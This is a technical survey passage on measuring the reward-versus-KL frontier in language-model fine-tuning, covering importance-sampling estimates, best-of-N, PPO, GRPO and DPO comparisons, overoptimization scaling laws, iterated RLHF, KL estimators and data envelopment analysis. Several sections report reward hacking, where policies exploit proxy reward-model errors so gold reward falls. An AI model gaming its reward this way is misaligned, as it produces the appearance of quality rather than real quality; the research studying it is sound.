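Four samples with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 would give the same result as the four-response example in the previous section, a gain of 0.99 at 0.44 nats when $\lambda=1$, whether the base policy had four possible responses or four million. The calculation gives the exact frontier for an imaginary base policy that produces each of the $n$ samples with probability $1/n$. A policy that chooses only among those samples can be at most $\log n$ nats from this base policy, which is 6.9 nats for 1,000 samples and 9.2 for 10,000. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the weight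 shifts to the highest-scoring samples until one response has all of it, and the estimated reward stops rising at that response's score.

The estimated frontier is also too low on average at every budget. The inequality behind the square-root ceiling implies that the highest attainable reward is the minimum over $\lambda$ of $\lambda K+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\lambda}]$. The estimate replaces the expectation with a sample average, whose logarithm is too low on average. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that this error is of order $1/n$ for bounded rewards. Taking the minimum over noisy values lowers the estimate further. Adding prompts reduces the noise but not the downward bias.

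A constructed example with normally distributed rewards shows how large the error is at the far end of the curve, where it is worst. Gains are measured in standard deviations of the base policy's reward.

| Samples per prompt | Largest possible KL estimate (nats) | Expected gain estimate there | True frontier at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
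| 10,000 | 9.21 | 3.85 | 4.29 |

Reweighting samples from one distribution to study another is called importance sampling, and the number of samples it needs is usually estimated from the variance. For normal rewards, *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the standard deviation of the estimated $\log\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\lambda}]$ as $\sqrt{(e^{\sigma^2/\lambda^2}-1)/n}$. Since $\sigma^2/\lambda^2=2K$, reducing this to 0.1 for one prompt takes about 5,400 samples at $K=2$ nats and 300,000 at $K=4$.

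According to *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015), variance calculations usually give a sample size far larger than necessary. The paper proves that roughly $e^K$ samples are necessary and sufficient, up to a factor that depends on how much the logarithm of the weight varies. With far fewer, the reweighted sample usually consists entirely of responses that the tilted policy would seldom produce. The factor is large here. When $K$ is 8 nats, $e^K$ is about 3,000, but with normal rewards the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 4, and adding one standard deviation to the exponent raises the sample size to about 160,000.

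A quick check is to divide $n$ by the exponential of the estimated KL divergence. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes this as an effective sample size, which always lies between 1 and $n$. A value near 1 means that one response has almost all the weight and the estimate cannot be used as a limit.

A high effective sample size doesn't prove that the estimate is good. Suppose the base policy solves a maths problem once in 10,000 attempts, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. A policy that always solved it would gain almost 1 at a KL divergence of 9.2 nats from the base policy. But a batch of 1,000 samples has a 90% chance of containing no correct answer. All the rewards are then zero, all the weights are equal, and the estimated frontier is a single point with no gain and a perfect effective sample size of 1,000. Resampling the same batch would give error bars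 of zero width. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) similarly notes that, in training on rewards of this kind, reweighting can help only once good responses appear in the sample. By its formula, a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer here takes about 30,000 samples.

### Best-of-N and three training methods against the estimate

Monteiro Paes and colleagues applied the method to two tasks. For summarization, the base policy was a Pythia-1B model fine-tuned to summarize Reddit posts, and the reward came from a second Pythia-1B model trained on people's choices between summaries. For safety, the base policy was Zephyr-7B, and the reward came from a Zephyr-7B model trained on safety comparisons. The safety prompts came from a collection designed to elicit harmful answers. The researchers drew 10,000 responses per prompt and varied $\lambda$ from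 0.01 to 10.

The estimates converged with fewer samples at large penalties than at small ones. Curves from 10 or 100 samples were too low and ended early, as expected from the argument above, while those from 1,000 and 10,000 nearly coincided over most of the range. The researchers conclude that about 1,000 samples suffice. That seems right for moderate budgets, but a curve from 1,000 samples cannot extend past 6.9 nats, so it cannot be used to check the 10,000-sample curve beyond that point.

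For best-of-N, they tried values of $N$ up to 10,000 and used an estimator from Beirami and colleagues to place each on the KL axis. The estimator uses the base policy's probability $\varepsilon$ of the selected response. When $N\varepsilon$ is small, it is close to the conventional formula, and when $N\varepsilon$ is large it levels off near $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, as the true divergence does when one response is selected nearly every time. Beirami and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that the estimator's average never falls below the true divergence, and this held in tens of thousands of random numerical trials. If they are right, any error in that average makes best-of-N look slightly worse than it is.

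The sweeps for PPO, GRPO and DPO each covered 13 to 18 settings per task. The table gives the highest gain that any run in a sweep reached within the KL range of the estimated limit.

| Method | Safety: highest gain up to 9.14 nats | Share of limit | Summarization: highest gain up to 7.96 nats | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 100% | 0.387 | 100% |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 98% | 0.385 | 99% |
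| GRPO | 2.117 | 77% | 0.282 | 73% |
| PPO | 2.084 | 75% | 0.214 | 55% |
| DPO | 1.690 | 61% | 0.218 | 56% |

The main plots show one run per method. For PPO on summarization, the researchers left out the two highest runs because they were too noisy. The best remaining run gained 0.187, or 48% of the limit.

### How much the gaps mean

Best-of-N's near-perfect score at the top of the range is weaker evidence than it looks. At 9.14 nats, 10,000 samples have an effective size of about 1.1, so the estimated limit of 2.764 is little more than the average gap between the best of 10,000 responses and a typical one. That gap is exactly the gain from best-of-10,000, so the two figures would be close even if the true frontier were much higher.

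In the example with normal rewards, best-of-10,000 would even exceed the estimated limit. It gains 3.85 standard deviations at 8.2 nats, but the estimated limit doesn't reach 3.85 until 9.2 nats. The true frontier at 8.2 nats is 4.05 standard deviations.

The middle of the curve is more informative because the estimate is more reliable there. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found best-of-$N$ on or near the limit at every budget. Yang and colleagues had proved that it is close to the limit only for the case where responses grow long and $N$ grows with them. A calculation with normally distributed rewards suggests that a small gap remains at ordinary values of $N$, with best-of-100 achieving 93% of the gain attainable at its KL divergence.

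The bias works the other way for the trained models, because if the estimated limit is too low, PPO, GRPO and DPO are even further from the true one. However, the table compares each method's highest gain with the highest point of the limit, and some runs levelled off long before the end of the range. A run that peaked at 4 nats should be compared with the limit at 4 nats, which is lower. For such runs, the gap at equal KL is therefore smaller than the table implies, although the PPO and GRPO curves were well below the limit at every budget tested.

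Picking the best run from each sweep favors the training methods. On the safety task, PPO's highest gain ranged from 0.918 to 2.084 depending on the settings, and DPO's from 0.512 to 1.690. GRPO's range was narrower, from 1.886 to 2.117. Since a change of settings can double the gain, better settings may lie outside the sweep, though that is less likely for GRPO on this task, given its narrow range.

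PPO and GRPO each gave similar results across five random seeds, measured by the area under the curve of gain against KL. These areas are hard to reconcile with the sweeps. PPO's area on summarization was between 1.7 and 2.4, but even a run that held the sweep's top gain of 0.214 from 0 to 7.96 nats would have an area of only 1.7. PPO also ranks above GRPO by area on both tasks, the reverse of their order in the table. The areas are reasonable evidence that the seed matters little, but they don't establish which algorithm is more efficient.

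Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested two tasks and two fairly small models, which is not enough to establish the "structural limitation" they see in current reinforcement learning methods. Another possible cause is the reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a policy usually produces, the training objective is almost flat and progress is slow, however accurately the model ranks those responses. This may have happened in the summarization task. The best of thousands of summaries scored less than 0.4 above the average, which would put the standard deviation near 0.1 if the scores were roughly normal. GRPO in its usual form divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of samples, which may partly explain why it did better than PPO on this task.

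PPO and GRPO optimized the reward used to score them, but DPO learned only from preference pairs. Some of DPO's shortfall may therefore reflect a difference between the preferences in those pairs and the scoring model's rewards.

The vertical axis for all four methods is the score from the same learned reward model, so the experiment measures how efficiently each method raises that score, not true quality. A method that came closer to this limit might produce worse text if it exploited the reward model's errors more.

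### Tilting by a proxy and scoring by the gold reward

The same samples can also be used to estimate true quality if they have gold scores. Setting $r$ to the proxy reward and $r'$ to the gold reward in the covariance formula gives the gold gain of a policy that optimizes the proxy exactly. The KL estimate uses the proxy's weights. Varying $\lambda$ traces the proxy-optimized curve, including any peak and decline within the KL range the samples cover. Setting both rewards to the gold reward gives the attainable frontier from the same data.

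Gold scores from people are expensive, so a researcher can score all 10,000 responses with the proxy, draw a few dozen of them with probabilities $w_i$, and ask people to rate only those. The average of these ratings estimates the gold reward of the proxy-optimized policy, and the average for an unweighted draw estimates that of the base policy.

The two curves should be compared at equal KL. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact formula for the gold reward lost by using a proxy, but it compares the two policies at equal $\lambda$, where they can be at different distances from the base policy. If the proxy in the four-response example is exactly twice the gold reward, then at $\lambda=1$ tilting by the proxy raises the gold reward by 1.34 and tilting by the gold reward raises it by 0.99, so the formula gives a loss of −0.35. Both policies lie on the frontier, and the loss is negative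 only because the proxy-tilted policy is 0.93 nats from the base policy while the gold-tilted policy is 0.44 nats from it.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues infer that reward hacking grows exponentially from the exact formula, where the proxy's error, divided by $\lambda$, appears in an exponent. They also prove that the loss is at most a constant times the proxy's root-mean-square error under the base policy. For rewards between $-B$ and $B$, the constant can be as large as $e^{2B/\lambda}/\lambda$. The direct estimate from samples is far more useful than this bound. For the proxy that swaps the top two of the four responses, the bound with that constant is about 16 at $\lambda=1$, while the actual loss is 0.41 and the rewards span only 3.

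Such an estimate can catch errors that don't show up in the proxy's training data. A reward model's training loss depends only on the score difference within each compared pair. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe a case with two clusters of responses, where annotators compare responses only within a cluster. Adding 10 points to every score in one cluster and subtracting 10 from every score in the other leaves the loss unchanged. The reward model would look perfect on its training data, yet optimizing it would push the policy into the favoured cluster regardless of quality. Samples from the base policy include both clusters, so gold scores on them would expose the problem.

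The same test can show whether averaging several reward models helps. In theory, if the models' errors are independent and average to zero, the gap in gold reward between optimizing their mean and optimizing the gold reward itself shrinks as one over the square root of the number of models. Averaging does not remove errors that all the models share, so some gap may remain. Reweighting the samples by the averaged score and checking their gold scores would measure it.

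Samples from the base policy are unlikely to reveal flaws in the proxy that the policy almost never triggers. If one response in a million earns an undeserved top score from the proxy, 10,000 samples have about a 1% chance of including it. A policy that always gives that response has a KL divergence of only 13.8 nats from the base policy, so a long training run could find the flaw even if the samples missed it.

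## Controlled training sweeps: gold reward measured as optimization increases

Samples from the base policy seldom contain the flaws that long training can produce. Researchers therefore also optimize policies increasingly hard against a proxy and measure the gold reward along the way. Gao and colleagues introduced this kind of experiment, and most later sweeps use the same design.

### The original sweep

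The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following system. Gao and colleagues used its scores to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO. They scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

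With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

$$R_{\mathrm{BoN}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Each method has its own $\alpha$, which sets the early gains, and $\beta$, which sets how quickly further optimization erodes them. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. Gao and colleagues attribute the erosion mostly to the proxy's unreliable scores on responses unlike those in its training data.

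The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to $N=1{,}000$, about 6 nats, before running best-of-60,000, which reaches about 10 nats. The new results matched the formula's prediction.

The formula for reinforcement learning has weaker support. It fit and extrapolated better than several alternatives, but its slope is infinite at $d=0$, and Gao and colleagues say that it probably fails there. For rewards without heavy tails it has to fail there, because the gain can't exceed $\sigma\sqrt{2K} = \sigma\sqrt2\,d$, which has a finite slope.

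### Where the curves peak

The slope of the best-of-N formula is $\alpha-2\beta d$, which is zero at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. The peak is therefore at a KL divergence of $\alpha^2/4\beta^2$, and its height is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. A figure caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but that is the distance $d$ at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha-\beta-\beta\log d$, which is zero at $\log d=\alpha/\beta-1$. The peak is therefore at a KL divergence of $e^{2(\alpha/\beta-1)}$, and its height is $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$.

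The table shows a constructed example with $\alpha=1$ for both methods, $\beta=0.1$ for best-of-N and $\beta=0.4$ for reinforcement learning. The last column is the ceiling for normally distributed gold rewards with a standard deviation of 1.

| KL (nats) | Gold gain, best-of-N | Gold gain, reinforcement learning | Ceiling $\sqrt{2K}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 1.45 | 2.83 |
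| 9 | 2.10 | 1.68 | 4.24 |
| 20.1 | 2.47 | 1.79 (peak) | 6.34 |
| 25 | 2.50 (peak) | 1.78 | 7.07 |
| 64 | 1.60 | 1.35 | 11.31 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 14.14 |

Nobody could observe this best-of-N peak, since reaching 25 nats takes about 200 billion draws per prompt. Reinforcement learning can reach its peak in training, but the location is hard to predict because it depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ by 10% moves this peak from 20 nats to 35, but moves the best-of-N peak only from 25 to 31. A fit to runs that all stop before the peak therefore gives a poor estimate of where the peak is.

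### The KL penalty, and KL as a common scale

Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without a KL penalty, then tested the effect of adding one. At a given KL divergence, runs with a penalty reached a higher proxy reward but no measurably higher gold reward. The penalty made runs settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. If it holds, a method can raise the proxy more efficiently without being any better for true quality. The gaps that Monteiro Paes and colleagues found between algorithms, measured on the reward being optimized, may then be weak evidence about gold reward.

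PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize. The KL of best-of-N grows with the logarithm of $N$, but under PPO it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached the higher peak. Because of these results, they warn against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimized.

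In a comparison of only two policy sizes, size mattered less than expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better and gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

DPO and related methods overoptimize even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained summarization models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tested seven KL penalty strengths. In place of a gold reward, they used the win rate, the share of 256 prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a reference summary.

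Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. With weak penalties, most models did best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest models overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest ones trained with IPO hardly overoptimized.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the preference data constrain the trained policy. In their simplest example, one comparison favors response A over B and another favors B over A. If the base policy gives A and B equal probability, any trained policy that also does so minimizes the DPO loss. This includes a policy that splits its answers between A and B, and one that nearly always gives a third response that nobody compared. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so training can move a lot of probability to text that no annotator has judged.

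The choice of objective can also change the curve. KL-penalized reinforcement learning minimizes the trained policy's KL divergence from the tilted policy. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu et al., 2024) shows that DPO corresponds to minimizing the divergence in the opposite direction. Both have the same solution if the network can represent the tilted policy. If it can't, reinforcement learning concentrates on the tilted policy's most likely responses, while DPO spreads probability across all of them and also gives some to poor responses in between.

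The formula from the original sweep fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is the best-of-N shape, fitted about as well as the original formula, so there is no reason here to prefer that formula's logarithm. The win rates are also noisy, because with 256 prompts a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

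### More comparisons

In the original sweep, proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted preferences hardly better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised the gold reward, but Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how much. Aouad and colleagues' theory predicts that when data are the limiting factor, the highest gain grows as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons.

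They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by the 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each of 128 test prompts, they drew 8,192 responses from a 4-billion-parameter base policy. They then optimized against each proxy, using best-of-N and reweighting the samples towards the tilted policy, and recorded the highest gold gain along each curve.

The function $a+b\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted these peaks closely, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation that a fit accounts for) between 0.947 and 0.992 across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and method. For the smallest proxy with exact labels and best-of-N, $R^2$ was 0.992, compared with 0.803 for a fit in $\sqrt M$ and 0.571 for a fit in $M$. This is good evidence that returns to data diminish very quickly.

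The evidence for the square root is much weaker. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.990, and slightly better when the labels were noisy, though neither difference was statistically significant. The two larger proxies significantly favored $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were exact. The two functions are hard to tell apart over this range. If they are scaled to agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise.

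The way Aouad and colleagues picked the peaks could also make returns to data seem to diminish faster than they do. Each peak is the highest value on a grid that stops at best-of-8,192, or about 8 nats. If the best proxies were still improving there, their recorded peaks are too low.

The design also varies the number of prompts and training updates along with the number of comparisons. Every prompt contributes 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covers 2 prompts and the largest covers 1,000. Training makes one pass in batches of 600, so the smallest dataset allows one update and the largest allows 500. In an earlier check by Gao and colleagues, training four times on the same comparisons left the gold reward unchanged, while using four times as many distinct comparisons improved it substantially. This suggests that the number of updates is not the important factor, but neither experiment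 separates the effect of more comparisons from that of more prompts.

Aouad and colleagues trained no policies, and they leave that test to future work.

### Repeated rounds

Developers often collect new comparisons on the latest policy's responses, retrain the proxy and optimize again. Gao and colleagues derived what their formula implies for this. Suppose each of $k$ rounds covers a distance of $d/k$, the distances add up, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same. The total gain is then

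$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

With the coefficients from the constructed example, four rounds would raise the peak from 1.79 to 7.17, at 16 times the KL divergence. The formula can't hold for very large $k$, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, because the predicted gain at a fixed distance would grow without limit.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF, mostly with eight random seeds, and added comparisons on 1,000 prompts in each round. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. For most designs, improvements became small after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

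The best design trained each new proxy on all the comparisons collected so far and restarted from the base policy every round. Training on only the newest comparisons also clearly beat the first round, so collecting comparisons from the current policy helped even without a larger dataset. Continuing from the previous round's policy, which is closest to what the formula assumes, did worst. Those policies overoptimized early and never recovered, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. These results don't cleanly refute the formula, because Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in each round, and a developer following the formula would have stopped sooner.

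Their KL divergences are far larger than those in the best-of-N experiments. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero beyond about 200 nats. A policy that always gave one particular 100-token response would be 200 nats from the base policy if the base policy gave each token a probability of about 14%, so a budget of that size allows a policy to always give almost any sensible response of that length. The KL limit therefore hardly constrains quality, and the collapse must come from the proxy or the training.

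### What a gold reward can stand for

In all these sweeps, the gold reward comes from a model. Gao and colleagues note that their setup leaves out a second source of overoptimization, the mismatch between the gold labels and what people want.

Two features of the design may make overoptimization look milder than it would be with human judges. The gold model and proxy often come from the same model family, so they may share errors, which then count as quality. The labels are also usually free of noise, whereas people disagree with each other and are inconsistent in their own judgments. Aouad and colleagues avoided the first problem by using a Llama gold model with Qwen proxies, and tested the second by adding noise that flipped about a third of the labels.

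The gold model is also least reliable at large KL divergences, where the policy produces text unlike anything in the gold model's training data. Both the decline in gold reward and the location of its peak therefore depend on scores that nobody has checked.

In a sweep from October 2026, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*) trained story-writing policies against language models that compare two stories and pick the better one. The gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes, agreed with the votes on 79% of unseen pairs. The researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

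In one run, the policy's rating from the judge it was training against rose from 1808 to 1972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. A drop of that size means the gold judge would prefer the earlier policy's stories about 85% of the time.

Accuracy on a fixed test set did not predict which judges were best to train against. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often on human-written stories. But judges that answered immediately produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

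This ranking depends on which model is the gold judge. When Raychev and colleagues used a different model to compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, it chose those from the policies trained with immediate-answer judges 42 times, which is close to chance. In one of the highly rated policies, 94% of the stories began with the same line. A judge that compares only two stories at a time can't detect how common that repetition is, although a person reading many of the stories would notice it.

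Whether the attainable frontier must be concave also depends on the form of the gold measure. A win rate against fixed reference texts is an average over responses, so the argument for concavity still applies. An Elo rating is a nonlinear function of win rates, so choosing at random between two policies does not average their ratings, and a frontier drawn in Elo units need not be concave.

### Measuring how far a trained model has moved

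The horizontal axis is also an estimate, because computing the exact KL divergence of a trained model would require summing over every possible response. The simplest estimate is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over responses sampled from the trained policy. It is correct on average, but it can be noisy and even negative, although true KL divergence is never negative.

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) compares this simple estimate with two alternatives. One, proposed by John Schulman and common in training software, adds $\pi_0/\pi-1$ to each term. This addition averages zero in theory and prevents negative terms. The other uses the probabilities a language model computes for every possible next token. At each position in a sampled response, it computes the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions,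 and it sums these over the response. This second alternative is correct on average, never negative and never noisier than the simple estimate.

One test of the estimators used a small model trained to write positive film reviews. With one sample for each of 512 prompts, the simple average and the token-by-token method both gave 6.76 nats, with standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.11 respectively. Schulman's estimator gave 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54.

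Amini and colleagues attribute the low average to numerical instability, but a sample that misses rare responses can also lower it. The added term is usually negative and averages zero only because of a few responses that the base policy gives much more often than the trained one. Without those responses, the estimate can be too low by up to 1 nat.

Such errors matter when a researcher compares runs with a limit. A run exactly on the normal-reward frontier at 6.76 nats would appear 0.13 standard deviations above it if its recorded divergence were 6.28. Raychev and colleagues decline to infer a KL-limited frontier from their KL records because the records had been smoothed and included some negative values. They report that the weakest of five penalties gave the highest gold ratings, which suggests that the policies trained with it had not yet moved too far from the initial policy.

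### Why a fitted curve is not a frontier

Least-squares fits describe average results, as did the early statistical work on production. Wolf and colleagues call their curves a "Pareto front", but each point is the mean gold reward of all seeds within a range of KL. If eight seeds average 1.0 and the best reaches 1.4, the plotted point is 1.0, although 1.4 is attainable unless noise explains the difference. Adding a badly trained run would lower that mean without lowering the frontier.

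The fitted curves are also specific to one training recipe. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with each of two estimators of the KL penalty's gradient, keeping the base policy, the reward and the rest of the algorithm the same. The less noisy estimator produced 76% of the points on the combined upper boundary, and 95% of those below 5 nats. If they had used only the older estimator, most of the measured boundary would have been lower, even though the attainable frontier was the same.

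Apart from noise and errors in the KL estimate, every gold reward measured in a sweep is still a lower bound on the frontier $R^*(K)$ at that run's KL divergence and at every larger one. The formulas of Gao and colleagues are useful instead for predicting when a developer who keeps the same recipe should stop training.

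## Data envelopment analysis: drawing the boundary around a set of runs

Each measured run provides a lower bound on the attainable frontier, and the free disposal hull (FDH) combines these bounds. At each KL budget, it takes the highest gain of any run within that budget. The resulting staircase rises wherever a run has a higher gain than every run with less KL. "Free disposal" is the economists' term for being able to waste an input. For example, a farm that can grow a crop with 80 hours of work can also spend 100. This holds automatically for a KL budget, because a run can use less KL than the budget allows.

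Data envelopment analysis (DEA) adds the assumption that averages of attainable points are also attainable, which replaces the staircase with straight lines between the best runs. According to *Nonparametric Models of Production* (Simar and Wilson, 2026), Charnes and colleagues turned Farrell's boundary into a linear program in 1978, and Deprins, Simar and Tulkens proposed the staircase version in 1984.

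### Eight runs

The eight runs in this constructed example share a base policy and a gold reward. Gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of its reward. The base policy is a ninth point, with zero KL and zero gain.

| Run | KL (nats) | Gold gain | FDH score | DEA score | DEA score, constant returns | Share of $\sqrt{2K}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
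| B | 2 | 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 1.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| D | 4.5 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| E | 8 | 2.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| F | 8 | 1.7 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| G | 12.5 | 2.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| H | 18 | 2.2 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.37 |

A run's FDH score is its gain divided by the highest gain of any run with no more KL. B scores 1.2/1.6, or 0.75, because C gained more at the same KL. F also scores below 1 because E gained more with no more KL, and H scores below 1 because G gained more (2.7) with 5.5 nats less.

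D has an FDH score of 1 only because no single run within 4.5 nats did better. The straight line from C to E passes through 2.02 at 4.5 nats, so D's DEA score is 1.8/2.02, or 0.89.

For a run with KL divergence $K$ and gain $g$, the DEA score comes from the linear program

$$\max_{\varphi,\,w}\;\varphi\quad\text{subject to}\quad \varphi g\le\sum_i w_i g_i,\qquad \sum_i w_iK_i\le K,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1,\qquad w_i\ge 0,$$

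where the sums run over all the observed points, including the base policy. The score is $1/\varphi$. This version is "output-oriented", meaning that it holds the input fixed and looks for more output.

The weights describe a mixed policy that answers each prompt from run $i$ with probability $w_i$. The first constraint requires the mixture to gain at least $\varphi$ times as much as the run under evaluation, and the second keeps its average KL at or below that run's KL. The last two constraints make the weights valid probabilities. For D, $\varphi$ is 1.12, and the mixture answers from C with probability 7/12 and from E with probability 5/12. Restricting every weight to 0 or 1 turns the program into FDH.

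In most industries, nobody can be sure that such averages are attainable, and Simar and Wilson list several empirical studies whose data don't support the assumption. For KL and average gold reward, the coin-tossing argument for the concavity of $R^*(K)$ proves it. A developer could deploy the mixture of C and E without training anything, and it would beat D. Its KL divergence would be at most 4.5 nats, and only about 3.8 if C and E never gave the same response. With exact measurements, the DEA boundary is therefore a lower bound on the attainable frontier. FDH is the better benchmark for a developer who must deploy a single network, since a mixture needs two.

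Ratios work here because the base policy provides a natural zero, but they aren't meaningful for runs that end up no better than the base policy, as over-optimized runs often do. Replacing $\varphi g$ with $g+\beta$ and maximizing $\beta$ gives the vertical gap, which Simar and Wilson describe as a directional distance. This gap remains meaningful when a gain is zero or negative. It is 0.40 for B, 0.22 for D, 0.90 for F and 0.50 for H.

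The direction of measurement matters a lot where the boundary is nearly flat. H achieves 81% of the best gain at its KL (the output-oriented score), but the boundary reaches H's gain at 5.6 nats, 31% of the KL that H used (the input-oriented score). The output-oriented score suits a developer with a fixed KL budget, and the input-oriented score suits a developer who wants to reach a given quality with as little KL as possible.

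### Why constant returns are wrong here

Under constant returns to scale, doubling the input $x$ doubles a producer's maximum output $g(x)$. *Asymptotic distribution of conical-hull estimators of directional edges* (2010) gives the condition as $g(ax)=a\,g(x)$ for every positive $a$. DEA imposes it by dropping the constraint that the weights sum to 1, which lets it scale up a small run without limit.

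The boundary then becomes a straight line from the base policy through A, the run with the most gain per nat (1.6 standard deviations), so only A is efficient. E's efficiency falls to 0.20 because the line reaches 12.8 standard deviations at 8 nats, although no policy can gain more than 4 standard deviations at that distance if the base policy's gold rewards are normally distributed.

The small run wins because of the shape of the frontier, regardless of how well it was trained. $R^*(K)$ is concave and its gain starts from zero, so the attainable gain per nat can only stay level or fall as the budget grows. With normal rewards, this gain per nat is $\sqrt{2/K}$ standard deviations. The variable-returns version, which includes the sum constraint, allows for this decline. It would also permit a boundary whose average gain per nat rises with the budget at first, but including the base policy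 among the points rules that out.

This is an easy mistake to make in software. Wang and Zelenyuk (2024), in *Data Envelopment Analysis*, print short R and MATLAB programs that use constant returns unless the user changes the setting. The programs also report $\varphi$ rather than its reciprocal, so an inefficient run gets a score above 1.

### Efficient runs can be far from the limit

An efficiency score of 1 means that nothing else in the set did better. E lies on both the FDH and DEA boundaries, but it achieves only 65% of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, the limit that Aouad and colleagues prove in their model with normally distributed rewards. A and C, the runs closest to that limit, reach only 80%.

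*Assignment at the Frontier* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2025) states that the upper boundary of the data is the true frontier exactly when some producers at each input level come arbitrarily close to full efficiency. If even the best producers fall short by the same amount at every input level, the boundary has the right shape but is too low. If the smallest shortfall varies with the input, the shape is also wrong. In the example, the shortfall from the normal limit grows from 0.2 for A to 0.4 for C, 1.4 for E and 2.3 for G. The boundary therefore flattens much sooner than the frontier, and a developer who mistook the boundary for the frontier would conclude that KL beyond 8 nats is almost worthless.

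Real sweeps probably have the same problem. Runs that optimize the same flawed proxy all lose gold reward to its errors, and these losses tend to grow with KL. More runs of the same kind would bring the boundary closer to the highest gold reward this proxy allows, which may be well below $R^*(K)$.

Their condition has an advantage over regression, though, because it allows inefficiency to depend on the input in any way. In training, the two are probably related, since a badly tuned run often drifts further from the base policy. An ordinary regression of gold reward on KL would mix the effect of this drift with the value of a larger budget. An upper boundary avoids this as long as some runs at each budget are nearly efficient.

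The boundary also depends on which methods are in the set. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) replace the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the training gradient, which steers the policy away from sharp peaks in the proxy reward. They report that a GPT judge preferred the resulting summaries more often than those from KL-penalized training. If such runs also had a higher gold reward at equal KL, adding them to a sweep would raise the boundary and lower the scores of older, unchanged runs.

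Published plots of reward against KL are often informal versions of FDH. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) compares RGPO with other training methods, using three random seeds for each. RGPO had the highest reward and the lowest KL of the online methods, which generate new responses during training, so it would be the only efficient one among them under FDH. That result describes those runs fairly, but it is little evidence of how much reward was attainable at the same KL.

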